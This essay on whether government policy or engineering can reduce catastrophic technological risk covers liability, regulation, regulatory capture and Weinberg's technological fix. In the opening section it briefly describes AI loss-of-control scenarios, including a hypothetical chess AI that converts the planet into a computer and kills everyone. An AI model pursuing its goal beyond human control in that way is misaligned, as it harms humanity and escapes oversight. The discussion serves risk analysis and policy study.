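# Can Public Policy Reduce Catastrophic Technological Risk, or Will Engineering Have to Do It?

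## What the dispute is about

Catastrophic technological risk is the chance that a technology, through accident, misuse or loss of control, causes harm to a large part of humanity or worse. The atomic bomb made the idea familiar after 1945, and people have since applied it to engineered viruses, plans for cooling the planet and artificial intelligence (AI). They disagree about who can reduce these risks. Some think governments can, by passing laws, signing treaties and paying for research. Others think governments are too slow, too ignorant or too close to industry to help much, or expect engineers to solve the problems engineering creates. Critics call this confidence in engineers a kind of denial.

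### What counts as a catastrophe

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, and writers differ on how bad "catastrophic" has to be. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and reserves "existential risk" for human extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 AI experts, sets a much lower threshold: more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses (which one severe hurricane can cause), or comparable damage to things like democracy. Probability estimates depend heavily on the threshold. The surveyed experts put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% over five years if nobody adds new safeguards, while forecasting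 tournaments with a threshold nearer 800 million deaths produced figures between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030.

An accident is a harm that nobody intended. At Chernobyl in 1986, a dangerous reactor design, poorly trained operators and reckless operation combined to cause a fire and meltdown. The law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts the toll at roughly 35 early deaths and about 4,000 projected deaths from cancer, which is terrible but far below the scale at issue here.

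Misuse is deliberate harm, such as a group releasing an engineered virus to kill as many people as possible. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

Loss of control is harder to define. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds significant differences between that definition and the one in the European Union's code of practice for AI. The usual example is a hypothetical one, which Baum (2014) relays in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*. A very capable AI, programmed to excel at chess, converts the planet into a computer for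 calculating better moves and kills everyone in the process, although nobody intended this and the machine did not malfunction.

The distinction matters because a remedy for one kind of harm may do nothing about another. Alignment, for instance, means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. Achieving this would help prevent loss of control, but an AI that does what its user intends will also help a user who wants a weapon. Much of the argument concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers change every few months.

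### What governments can do about it

A policy lever is a means by which a government changes what others do. This account considers regulation, security policy and public funding.

Regulation sets binding rules for products, facilities or conduct, backed by inspection and penalties. For example, a carmaker may not sell a car whose engine exceeds the legal limit for exhaust fumes. Security policy uses treaties, export controls, secrecy and safeguards to keep dangerous capabilities from states or groups. International inspectors, for instance, account for the uranium and plutonium in civilian nuclear plants so that a government cannot divert them to bombs unnoticed. Public funding steers work by giving or withholding money. In the mid-2010s, the US government stopped paying for certain experiments that could make highly lethal flu viruses spread between mammals, while experts assessed the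 danger.

### Three questions that people run together

1. Can government action lower the risk?
2. Could engineering lower it enough without government?
3. In practice, do promises of a technical solution displace policy?

The dispute involves three claims that need different kinds of evidence. To show that government action can lower a risk, one needs evidence only of some reduction that would not otherwise have happened. Showing that engineering alone would be enough is much harder, because it requires a standard for "enough" and cannot count safety devices that companies fit only because the law requires them. The claim that promises of a technical fix displace policy needs evidence that voters, legislators and companies do less now because they expect a fix later.

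Global warming shows how the answers can combine. Suppose that legal limits on greenhouse gases would reduce the danger, and that legislators neglect the limits because a cheap method of cooling the planet seems to be within reach. *Social Control of Technological Risks* raises this concern about climate engineering. Somebody who accepts both suppositions believes, without contradiction, that policy works and that the promise of a technical fix displaces it. Neglecting the limits does harm only because they would have worked.

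The worry applies even if the cooling method is an excellent technological fix, because legislators could still rely on it ten years too early. "Technological fix" is the physicist Alvin Weinberg's term for an engineered solution to a social problem that requires little or no change in people's behaviour.

Evidence that a technical measure removed a hazard also doesn't show that government had no part in it. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes that "no technical solutions are implemented in a vacuum". Someone has to pay for the measure, and someone has to make those who are reluctant adopt it. The market may do both in some industries, but that claim needs its own evidence.

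Surveys can also combine the questions. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to compare business as usual with a future in which organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against AI risks. The estimated chance of catastrophe fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities, and from 16.6% to 7% for competition between developers. These estimates don't isolate the effect of policy, because the scenario combines corporate and government efforts. It also leaves the measures so open that each expert may have imagined a different package. Supporters of regulation and supporters of company engineering could both cite the result. The panel assigned high responsibility to both governments and the developers of general-purpose AI.

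### The choice behind the dispute

The dispute arises largely because dangerous technologies are also useful; otherwise, everyone could leave them alone. Baum uses the term "great downside dilemma" for a situation in which civilisation must decide whether to take a risk that will greatly improve human life if it succeeds but may end civilisation if it fails.

Baum draws a comparison with playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people would refuse, but someone penniless with an illness they cannot afford to treat might reasonably consider it. The decision therefore depends on how bad life would be without the gamble, as well as on the number of bullets.

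This dilemma also arose in 1945, when some physicists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that the chance was exceptionally small and wrote that further work on the subject was "highly desirable", and the test went ahead.

Climate engineering poses a slower version of this dilemma. Particles in the upper atmosphere would block some sunlight and cool the planet, but they fall out within about five to ten years, so somebody must keep replacing them. If a war or a pandemic stopped the replacement flights, temperatures would rise quickly while people were still struggling with the first disaster. Baum thinks it quite plausible that civilisation could survive ordinary warming but collapse under this combination. Cutting emissions eases the dilemma by reducing both the harm of going without the particles and the size of the rebound if they run out. Baum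 also lists technologies that offer large benefits without the dilemma, including nuclear fusion power and products that use less energy.

With AI, the argument becomes one about values. Baum imagines an AI with a 50% chance of killing everyone and a 50% chance of doubling the human population without lowering the quality of life. The expected population is the same with or without it. If the chance of success rose to 51%, launching the AI would be the better choice by expected population, though presumably few people would recommend it.

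Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the roulette comparison. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people, and for Bostrom building it resembles risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal, because everyone now alive is going to die anyway. The simplest version of the model gives people 40 more years on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine holds everyone at the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy whenever

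(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%.

The 97% limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If life after the launch lasted 60 years instead of 40, the same calculation would put the limit at one third. It also counts only people who are alive now, as Bostrom states. The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that this leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about, and that Bostrom does not mention consent. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a step. Bostrom's earlier work supports the objection about future generations. It found that when everyone who might ever live is counted, very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of extinction. The 97% therefore reflects the choice of whose lives to count at least as much as it reflects anything about AI.

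Bostrom then allows for delay, which can be worthwhile if safety work lowers the risk quickly enough to outweigh the deaths that occur in the meantime. The dispute over government and engineering bears on who will do that work and who will get the builders to wait for it. Those who trust engineers expect them to remove the danger and keep the benefit, while those who trust governments doubt that this will happen in time unless a law or treaty slows the builders down or public money speeds up the safety work. A few people, such as the computer scientist Bill Joy, have called for giving up certain technologies altogether.

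### Reading a catastrophe that did not happen

Both camps appeal to history, and much of that history consists of disasters that never happened. When a feared catastrophe doesn't happen, policy or engineering may have prevented it, people may have been lucky, or the danger may have been smaller than they thought.

Later physics showed that the atomic test could not have ignited the atmosphere, but other cases remain open. In the 1970s biologists paused the first experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, tightened laboratory rules and then resumed, and no epidemic followed. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts this as a success of risk management, but concedes that one can also see it as a dangerous step and a lucky escape. A low death toll can also make a useful precaution look unnecessary. In the same article, projected radiation deaths from the 2011 Fukushima reactor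 failures round to zero, partly because the authorities evacuated the surrounding towns.

Statistics can show how little a clean record proves. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) addressed surgeons who reported no complications. If an event has probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is 5%, p is roughly 3/n. So after 100 operations without complications, the true complication rate could still be as high as 3%.

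Two rival states have had the bomb since 1949, and there has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the chance of nuclear war is 3/77, or about 3.9% a year, which would mean one war every 26 years on average. Risk analysis that Baum cites puts the yearly chance between 0.1% and 1%. The chance of 77 years without nuclear war is 46% if the yearly risk is 1%, and 93% if it is 0.1%, so a tenfold difference in risk makes the record only about twice as likely. It would take 3,000 years without nuclear war to bring the upper limit down to 0.1%. Even this is generous, because the rule treats every year as equally dangerous, and 1962 was more dangerous than 1995.

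Near misses should help people estimate risk, but people interpret them differently. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* reports that President Kennedy put the odds of war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one half, while McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, put them at one in 100. There is no way to decide between the two estimates. The record is even weaker evidence about dangers that would kill everybody. As *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* points out, no observer can find that their own species has died out, so our survival to date would look the same whether the world is safe or we have been lucky.

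The standard remedy is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the policy or the fix. This works fairly well where harm is frequent. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites estimates that pollution from coal power killed 23,600 Americans in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, and credits tighter controls for the decline. With thousands of deaths a year to study, a sceptic can test that explanation against others, such as plants closing for commercial reasons.

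Rare events provide so little data that even a large reduction in risk is hard to detect. Suppose a treaty halves a yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of no disaster over 50 years rises from 61% to 78%. No disaster is the most likely outcome with or without the treaty, and we can observe only one of the two cases, so 50 years without a disaster would be weak evidence that the treaty worked. The effects of policy and engineering are also hard to separate because the two tend to be introduced together. If a law requires a safety device and no accident follows, it is unclear whether the device prevented one and whether companies would have installed it without the law.

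Researchers can find part of the answer by comparing smaller, more common events. Airlines and nuclear operators track failures that stopped short of disaster. In AI, an uplift study gives two groups the same task, one with a model's help and the other with, say, only an internet connection, and the difference in their results measures what the model adds. But inferring the risk of a meltdown from minor faults, or of an epidemic from better scores on a laboratory exercise, requires a theory of how one leads to the other, and the two sides' disagreement is usually about that theory.

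## Why governments might be needed, and why they might fail

The case for government action rests on four premises about companies that develop dangerous technologies:

1. They do not bear the full harm they risk.
2. Courts cannot make them pay for it afterwards, because a catastrophe would cost more than they own.
3. Safety benefits people who have not paid for it, so markets supply too little.
4. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals.

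If these hold, even well-meaning managers will take risks that most people would reject, and only somebody with power over every company can stop them. Governments have that power. In most of the objections, critics accept at least part of this argument but deny that governments will use the power well.

### Harm that nobody can pay for

An externality is a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it, such as the neighbours of a smoky factory. New technologies often produce externalities. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the benefits of innovation tend to come immediately and go to particular people, while the harms come later and are spread across many people. A catastrophe might kill the developers too, so they have some reason to be careful whatever the law says. But a developer who weighs only their own life against a fortune may accept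 a risk that would look terrible if they also counted everyone else's lives.

Liability is the usual remedy. If courts make companies pay for the harms they cause, companies will treat those harms as their own costs. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains why this can fail, using the example of someone who has $30,000. They will treat an accident that brings a $100,000 judgment exactly like one that brings a $30,000 judgment, because either way they lose everything they have.

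Suppose a company has $10 billion in assets and a product with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. But the company can lose only its $10 billion in assets, so its expected liability is 1% of that, or $100 million. If it expects a $2 billion profit, it will launch the product, even if nobody else gains anything and the world is $8 billion worse off on average.

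The company will also spend too little on safety. Suppose $1 billion of testing would halve the risk, preventing $5 billion of expected harm but saving the company only $50 million in expected liability. A company that considers only its own finances will not run the tests.

Shavell's model generalises this. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, L the harm and y the company's assets. Society does best when x + p(x)L is as small as possible. A company that must pay for any accident it causes, and that cares only about average profit, minimises x + p(x)y instead. It stops spending when another dollar of care would save it less than a dollar. In the example, L is 100 times y, so another dollar at that point would still prevent about $100 of expected harm.

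The legal rule makes some difference to whether the company runs the tests. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law required, so taking that care removes all its liability. If the tests cost $80 million instead of $1 billion, the company would refuse them under strict liability, where they reduce its liability by $50 million, but run them under a negligence rule, where they reduce it by $100 million. At $1 billion, it would refuse them under either rule. A negligence rule also requires a court to decide how much care was enough, which is hard for a technology nobody has used before.

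The company has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Full cover at a fair price would cost $10 billion, and 99% of that would pay for losses the company would never bear anyway. A government could make insurance compulsory. The company would then launch only if the product was worth more than the harm it risked, which is the right test. However, Shavell shows that compulsory insurance can make companies less careful if insurers cannot observe their behavior. An electricity company with $200 million of its own at stake might pay for extra inspections at its nuclear plant, but skip them once a $1 billion policy covers the damage. The insurer would also need a trillion dollars to cover the largest harms, or it would be judgment-proof itself.

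Shavell's other remedies also have limits. A minimum asset requirement would exclude companies that could pay for the expected harm but not for the worst case. Making parent companies or shareholders liable helps only if they have money to lose and some control over what the company does. The threat of prison may deter managers who are willing to risk the firm's assets, but trials and prisons are expensive. Safety regulation is more direct because it requires companies to take precautions before they start. But a company that follows the rules pays nothing for the harm it might still cause, so it may launch too many dangerous products. The rules are also limited by what the regulator understands.

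The choice between courts and regulators depends on the risk. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) lists four considerations: who knows more about the danger, whether the responsible party could pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Catastrophes strengthen the case for regulation because the responsible party may be unable to pay for the damage and may never be sued. After a large enough disaster, there might be no court to sue in. But companies often understand their products better than officials do, which favours liability. Because each system has its own weakness, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) finds that using both is generally best.

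### Shared safety and impatient rivals

Something is a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others, and if nobody can stop people who don't pay from using it. Knowing how to prevent an engineered epidemic comes much closer to being a public good than good brakes, which aren't one because the driver who buys them gets most of the benefit.

Suppose a method for finding a dangerous fault would cost $100 million to develop and would save each of ten companies $30 million. The total savings would be $300 million, but no company will pay $100 million to save $30 million, and each would prefer the others to pay. The inventor could patent the method and charge for it, but accidents at companies that didn't buy it would harm everybody. A government can avoid both problems by paying for the work with taxes and giving the method away. Companies may still do some safety research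 to attract customers or staff, so the argument implies only that they will do too little.

Competition adds to the problem. Imagine two companies about to launch similar products. If both spend a year on tests, each earns $2 billion. If only one does, it earns $0.5 billion and its rival earns $3 billion. If neither does, faults and recalls leave each with $1 billion. Skipping the tests pays better whatever the other company does, so both skip them and earn $1 billion instead of $2 billion. A law requiring both to test would leave both richer. A company can therefore sincerely ask for regulation while declining to act alone, although the law will not help it against a rival outside the law's reach.

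Some writers go further and argue that competition between companies or states makes useful technologies almost inevitable. Cremer and Kemp (2021) give the steam engine as a counterexample in *Democratising Risk*. Early in the industrial revolution, water mills were more reliable and efficient, but steam engines appealed to factory owners because they could be installed in towns full of people desperate for work. If the owners' interests shaped the choice, different laws might have changed it. One example cannot show how often this happens, but it is evidence against treating every technological race as unstoppable.

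### The Collingridge dilemma

Even if all four premises are true, a government still has to know what to require, and when. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge argued that it would usually know too late. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes his argument that a technology is easiest to control early, when people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow".

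The effects of a new technology are hard to predict early because it can still develop in many directions, and because they depend on the products companies make from it and the habits people form around those products. The technology becomes harder to control later because the products then have owners, workers and customers who want to keep them. For example, changing the car in a city built around it would also require changing the city.

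Governments also face pressure to interpret uncertainty optimistically. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites research on fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how much fishing a stock can survive. Politicians face pressure to accept the higher estimates, so fleets catch too many fish.

Collingridge's answer was to choose technologies that leave room for mistakes. As Genus and Stirling describe it, he advised keeping several options open, preferring equipment with low fixed costs, and favouring many small units over a few huge ones. He distrusted projects such as nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, which took many years to build, tied up large sums and needed specialised infrastructure. His advice is good when a mistake costs money, but it helps much less when the first serious mistake could kill millions of people, because nobody can then correct the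 decision and try again.

### Parson's six types of risk

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, argues that the dilemma is real but that its extreme form is wrong, because industrial democracies have brought many technological risks under control. He explains this by separating two sets of conditions that Collingridge ties to the age of the technology. Knowledge conditions determine whether people understand a risk well enough to choose a response. Control conditions determine whether they have the technical, legal and political means to carry it out. Either can be good when the other is poor, and strength in one can make up for weakness in the other.

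| Type of risk | Knowledge | Control | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Managed well** | | | |
| New technology, familiar kind of harm | Good | Contested, but catches up | Exhaust fumes, industrial waste |
| Complex systems with built-in precaution | Limited | Strong | Nuclear power, aviation |
| Extreme risks from research | Very poor | Very strong | Early gene-splicing, particle colliders |
| **Managed badly** | | | |
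| Newly discovered kind of harm | Poor and disputed at first | Weak, because use is already widespread | Smog, ozone depletion |
| Harm that depends on how people respond | Poor | Weak, because users are scattered | Smartphones, climate engineering |
| Weakly defined technologies | Very poor | Very weak | AI, synthetic biology |

Most of the successes involve a familiar kind of harm. A new factory may use a process that regulators have never seen, but they can measure what comes out of the chimney and predict where it will go. Parson notes that even a disruptive invention doesn't change the chemical elements. Industry usually defeats the first attempt or two at regulation by arguing that controls are unnecessary or impossible. Those arguments weaken as the pollution grows and engineers demonstrate ways to reduce it. Regulation then catches up, provided that nature doesn't suffer a sudden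 and irreversible collapse first. Because the successes depend on that condition, they are poor evidence about catastrophes.

Complex systems such as nuclear plants fail rarely and in ways that are hard to trace, so nobody can calculate the danger exactly. Controlling the danger is easier because competent organisations run a fairly small number of facilities or standardised machines, and engineers can add layers of protection so that one failure does not lead to the next. Almost everyone also agrees that a meltdown or an air crash would be terrible, so people argue about details. Some precautions may be excessive, but some wasted effort is acceptable when regulators don't know which precaution will matter.

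Even less is known about extreme risks from research. When physicists prepared to collide heavy atomic nuclei at very high energies, a few experts took seriously the possibility that a collision might start a process that would destroy the Earth, while others thought this impossible. But only two enormous facilities could run the experiments, and in research generally, public agencies can attach conditions to their grants or pause the work. As with the early gene-splicing experiments, luck may be part of the reason no catastrophe has occurred.

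The first of the hard types is harm that people discover after a product is already in use everywhere. Scientists disagree in good faith about a new finding, companies that make the product have reason to prolong the disagreement, and regulators may need new legal powers before they can act. Parson concludes that a newly discovered kind of harm predicts trouble better than a new technology does, so a new machine that emits a known poison is an easier case.

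Other harms depend on what people do with an invention. When cars use less fuel, people drive more, which can undo up to a third of the saving. To foresee this, a regulator has to predict people's behaviour as well as the technology's physical effects. If the same tool can do good or harm, restricting it may be a mistake, but policing how millions of people use it is difficult and can threaten their liberty. Parson suggests looking at the history of gun control to see how hard this can be.

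This problem is worse for weakly defined technologies, which are collections of different methods and aims that share a name. Parson, writing around 2016, counted artificial intelligence, synthetic biology and nanotechnology among them. The shared name attracts extravagant promises and frightening predictions, and public debate then treats everything under it as one thing. But a system that helps design viruses needs very different rules from one that recommends films, which may need none. A law that covers all "AI" will burden harmless products, while a law that lists specific methods may miss dangerous ones invented later. Parson notes that scientists easily got around clumsy bans on cloning and stem-cell research as their methods advanced.

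Frontier AI fits the type less neatly than AI as a whole. If only a few companies can build the most capable models, a regulator can find them, as it can find nuclear plants. Control becomes harder once millions of people can use a model or others can copy it. In both situations, knowledge remains poor because the harm depends on abilities that developers may not have measured and uses they may not have imagined. Parson's scheme can therefore help governments decide which part of the field to regulate. It is less useful for forecasting because Parson based it on past cases and describes its types as overlapping and incomplete.

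For the hard types, Parson recommends acting before the evidence is complete. Assessors should be willing to study speculative dangers in a disciplined way, including how people might want to use a new capability. Governments should sometimes impose stricter controls than they expect to need, then adjust them as they learn. Waiting may not be an option with technologies like gene-editing kits, which hobbyists could buy for about $200. If thousands of people can work at home, a government must either intervene early in the research that makes such kits possible or hope for the best. Parson concedes that early controls will raise questions about appeals, accountability and democratic legitimacy, and will break with the custom that research may proceed unless someone shows a compelling reason against it.

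### Rules that fall behind

Controls that governments can adjust are also an answer to the complaint that law changes more slowly than technology. The policy analyst Adam Thierer makes this complaint in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022). He cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that American regulators had never updated 68% of federal regulations and had updated another 17% only once.

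These figures show that revision is rare, but they don't show how many of the rules needed it. A limit on a poison may still be sensible after 40 years, while a rule about the design of an AI model could be out of date within months. Parson proposes giving technically competent agencies more power to change the details, including some power to decide which products a law covers. Legislators would then have fewer details to correct later, but they would also hand more power to unelected officials, who need information from the companies they regulate.

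### Who the rules serve

This dependence makes it more likely that private interests will turn regulation to their own advantage, a process called regulatory capture. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". On this view, companies often ask for regulation themselves.

According to Stigler, industries mostly want protection from newcomers. A cash subsidy attracts new companies, which take a share of it, while a licensing system can keep them out. When Stigler wrote, the board that licensed American airlines had not let in one new major carrier since its creation in 1938. Industries can also use rules against substitutes. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to loads of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed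 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Voters put up with such rules because each loses only a little and has little reason to study the matter, while the industry has a great deal at stake.

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, think Stigler overstated the case. Stigler had found that states with longer railway journeys allowed heavier trucks, and inferred that railways fought trucks only where the two competed. But states with long journeys may simply be thinly populated, so heavy trucks endanger fewer people there. Contrary to the theory, the US government had within a few years removed many of the controls that protected airlines and trucking companies. Environmental and consumer laws also passed despite opposition from industry. Capture seems to be a common danger, but governments can sometimes resist it.

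A rule can also protect the public while shielding large companies from competition. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the economist Sam Peltzman's example of drug approval, which requires expensive proof of safety and effectiveness that large companies can afford more easily than small ones. For catastrophic risk, it matters whether capture weakens the safety rules or only makes it harder for newcomers to compete. Society might accept the higher prices that less competition may bring in return for fewer dangerous projects. But it gets nothing in return if the incumbents also persuade officials not to inspect them.

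*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, regulators who know less than the industry, and resources concentrated in a few companies as features of AI that make regulatory capture easier. Officials who recognise their own ignorance seek advice from experts, many of whom work for AI companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that lawyers, teachers, doctors and others whose work AI threatens might also use a central regulator to protect their incomes, which could make the rules too strict for reasons unrelated to safety.

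The American midterm elections of 2026 showed how hard it can be to identify a single "industry" position on AI regulation. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, a group with funding from the AI company Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favoured stricter regulation. Its rival Leading the Future, which is backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and wants lighter rules, spent at least $54 million. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48, but Leading the Future had backed many candidates in safe seats, so the totals don't show whose money achieved more. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) describes how political groups funded by the industry also had to change tactics after a backlash from both parties' voters.

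Anthropic's donations could be an attempt to burden smaller rivals, as Stigler's theory would suggest, or a request for rules that would let every company slow down together, as the argument about competition would suggest. The content of the rules is better evidence of the motive than the donations are. If the duties fall mainly on the largest developers, the rules are probably not meant to keep out small ones.

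### Innovation without permission

Thierer's larger argument is against the precautionary principle, which requires developers to show that a technology is safe before they may use it. Thierer prefers "permissionless innovation", which lets people experiment by default and deals with harms as they appear. Courts can award damages, and agencies can recall products or enforce consumer law. Thierer still sees a role for law, but wants it to give innovators the benefit of the doubt.

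The main reason governments might fail is that they can stop people from learning by trying things. Engineers improve a design by finding out how it fails, which they can't do if a government forbids them to test it. If people had demanded proof of safety before the first aeroplane flew, nobody would have learned how to make flying safe. Rules written in advance can also miss the real problem, because some faults appear only in use.

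Regulation can also do harm by preventing useful technologies from being developed. This harm is harder to notice than the harm from a bad drug, because nobody can identify the people an undeveloped drug would have saved. Thierer cites the writer J. Storrs Hall, who blames regulation for halting progress in nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation. Parson, who favours earlier controls, illustrates the harm with a calculation that replacing all American coal plants with Chernobyl-type reactors could have caused up to three Chernobyls a year and still saved lives, because coal smoke killed so many people.

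Suppose the invented company's product would bring customers $50 billion in benefits, on top of the company's $2 billion profit. If the expected harm is $10 billion, a ban would cost the world $42 billion on average. Requiring the $1 billion tests that halve the risk would raise the net benefit to $46 billion. The best rule here is to allow the product with safeguards, so the existence of an externality doesn't by itself justify a ban. But if the true risk is 10%, the expected harm is $100 billion, and launching without tests costs the world $48 billion on average. The right policy therefore depends on a probability that nobody knows early on.

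Regulation need not discourage innovation. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, point out that courts make mistakes, so a company cannot predict what damages it will owe. This uncertainty keeps some useful products off the market. Safety standards that a regulator sets in advance can reduce it. If the regulator has good information, regulation can therefore leave companies freer to innovate than lawsuits alone would.

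Thierer makes an exception to this argument, supporting strict precaution when harms are irreversible, catastrophic or a direct threat to life, as with autonomous weapons. The exception covers much of what is in dispute, and the remaining disagreement is over which technologies belong in it. Thierer thinks the vast majority of AI products do not, and wants critics to prove a danger through proper risk analysis. That seems reasonable for a film recommender, but for a frontier model the proof may become available only after the harm, which is Collingridge's problem. Compensation through the courts, the fallback, is also weakest for frontier models, because no company could pay for the damage.

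### Emergency powers

Governments can also do too much, especially when people are afraid. Cremer and Kemp call one form of this the "stomp reflex", in which governments respond to a threat by using emergency powers to reassert their authority and escape scrutiny. These powers let a government set aside ordinary laws temporarily, but they can remain in force indefinitely. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and the surveillance it supported was still running when Edward Snowden exposed it in 2013. Cremer and Kemp also point to the Roman Republic and Weimar Germany, where the routine use of emergency powers helped bring down the political order they were supposed to protect.

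Larger threats can seem to justify more extreme measures, and extinction is the largest threat of all. The need to respond to a nuclear attack within minutes became the justification for letting the US president alone order an attack that could kill tens of millions. The danger of nuclear weapons also became a justification for much more official secrecy, though Cremer and Kemp doubt that this did much to stop the weapons spreading. They worry that similar reasoning could lead to the surveillance of everyone. Bostrom has discussed a system in which all citizens wear cameras and microphones so that officials could stop anyone preparing to use a technology that could destroy civilisation. Cremer and Kemp reply that there is little evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States, and that the states and large companies that would run such a system are often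 building the dangerous technologies themselves.

They also cite a study of natural disasters which found more deaths where governments had more emergency provisions to use, after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. The powers may have made matters worse, but countries that write many such provisions may also differ in other ways, such as having weaker public services. The study is therefore a reason for caution about emergency powers, though it doesn't prove that they cause deaths.

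None of this is an argument against ordinary regulation. An inspector who checks a laboratory under a published law, and whose decisions the laboratory can appeal, is not using emergency powers. When a government does need emergency powers, a legislature can make them expire unless it votes to renew them. Cremer and Kemp want stronger democratic control, including assemblies where citizens discuss which risks they are willing to take. They note that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war, and they expect voters to resist measures that would sacrifice them for a distant goal. But famine and war are familiar, and voters may judge them better than a danger that has never occurred.

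This remedy is in tension with Parson's. Parson would let expert agencies act early and on limited evidence, because elected bodies may be too slow or too poorly informed. Cremer and Kemp distrust small groups of experts who decide which risks everyone else must run. A legislature could address both concerns by giving an agency a narrow power to pause dangerous projects before voters had made up their minds, requiring it to publish its reasons, and voting on any pause that lasted more than a few months.

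## What a technological fix is and when it works

Most objections to government would lose their force if engineers could remove a danger without anybody passing a law or changing their habits. In 1966 the physicist Alvin Weinberg argued that they sometimes could. He directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre, and wanted the government's laboratories to work on poverty, population growth and water shortages.

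### Fewer people to persuade

In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), Weinberg attributes social problems to many people behaving in ways that harm society. To solve such a problem, somebody has to persuade or force them all to behave differently, often by giving up something they want now for a later benefit. Weinberg calls this social engineering, and it includes laws, schooling and moral appeals. A technical project needs far fewer decisions. For example, once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, organising the bomb project was relatively simple.

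Weinberg therefore asked whether engineers could turn some social problems into technical ones. A fix might eliminate the problem without changing anyone's attitudes, or it might only change the problem enough to make it easier to solve. Most of his examples support the second claim, which is much weaker.

The idea is older than the name. *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (2018), by the historian Sean Johnston, traces it to Howard Scott, who led an American movement that wanted engineers to run society. In a story Scott liked to tell, passengers kept falling from the crowded outside platforms of streetcars. Laws, policing and public education all failed to prevent the falls, and engineers then built cars without platforms.

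Johnston's *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (2018) describes an early proposal that Weinberg made in letters in August 1965, days after riots in Watts, a black neighbourhood of Los Angeles. Riots seemed to happen in hot weather, so he suggested air-conditioning some 150,000 slum dwellings for about $40 million. He admitted the idea was "superficial and possibly heartless" but thought it might work. People in Watts were angry about racism, poverty and harsh policing, which cooler flats would not have changed. Whether air conditioning would have been a solution depends on whether the problem was the riots or the reasons for them.

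### The bomb, the IUD and seawater

Weinberg's boldest example was the hydrogen bomb, which he thought might be the nearest thing to a fix for war. For centuries, religious leaders had urged people to be good, without much success. The bomb made a large war suicidal, which gave even selfish leaders a reason to avoid one without changing human nature.

Nobody can say how much of the peace since then is due to the bomb and how much to luck. The bomb is also an awkward example for anybody worried about catastrophe, because it makes large wars rarer by making them deadlier. If such wars became ten times rarer but killed a hundred times as many people, expected deaths would rise tenfold.

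The intrauterine device (IUD), a contraceptive that a doctor places in the womb, is a better example. Weinberg saw it as a fix for rapid population growth. A woman with an IUD has to decide only once, rather than stay motivated to take a pill every day. Weinberg conceded that she still had to be willing, and that the device dealt with only part of the problem where men measured their manliness by how many children they had. Johnston adds that the IUD gave doctors a larger role in birth control. Fixes of this kind may work best when they shift power from the people with the problem to the experts.

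Weinberg's most detailed case was the water shortage in Southern California. A social engineer would have asked people to use less water or to stop moving there. Weinberg wanted to remove the salt from seawater with cheap energy from very large nuclear reactors, so that people would not need to give up their lawns and swimming pools.

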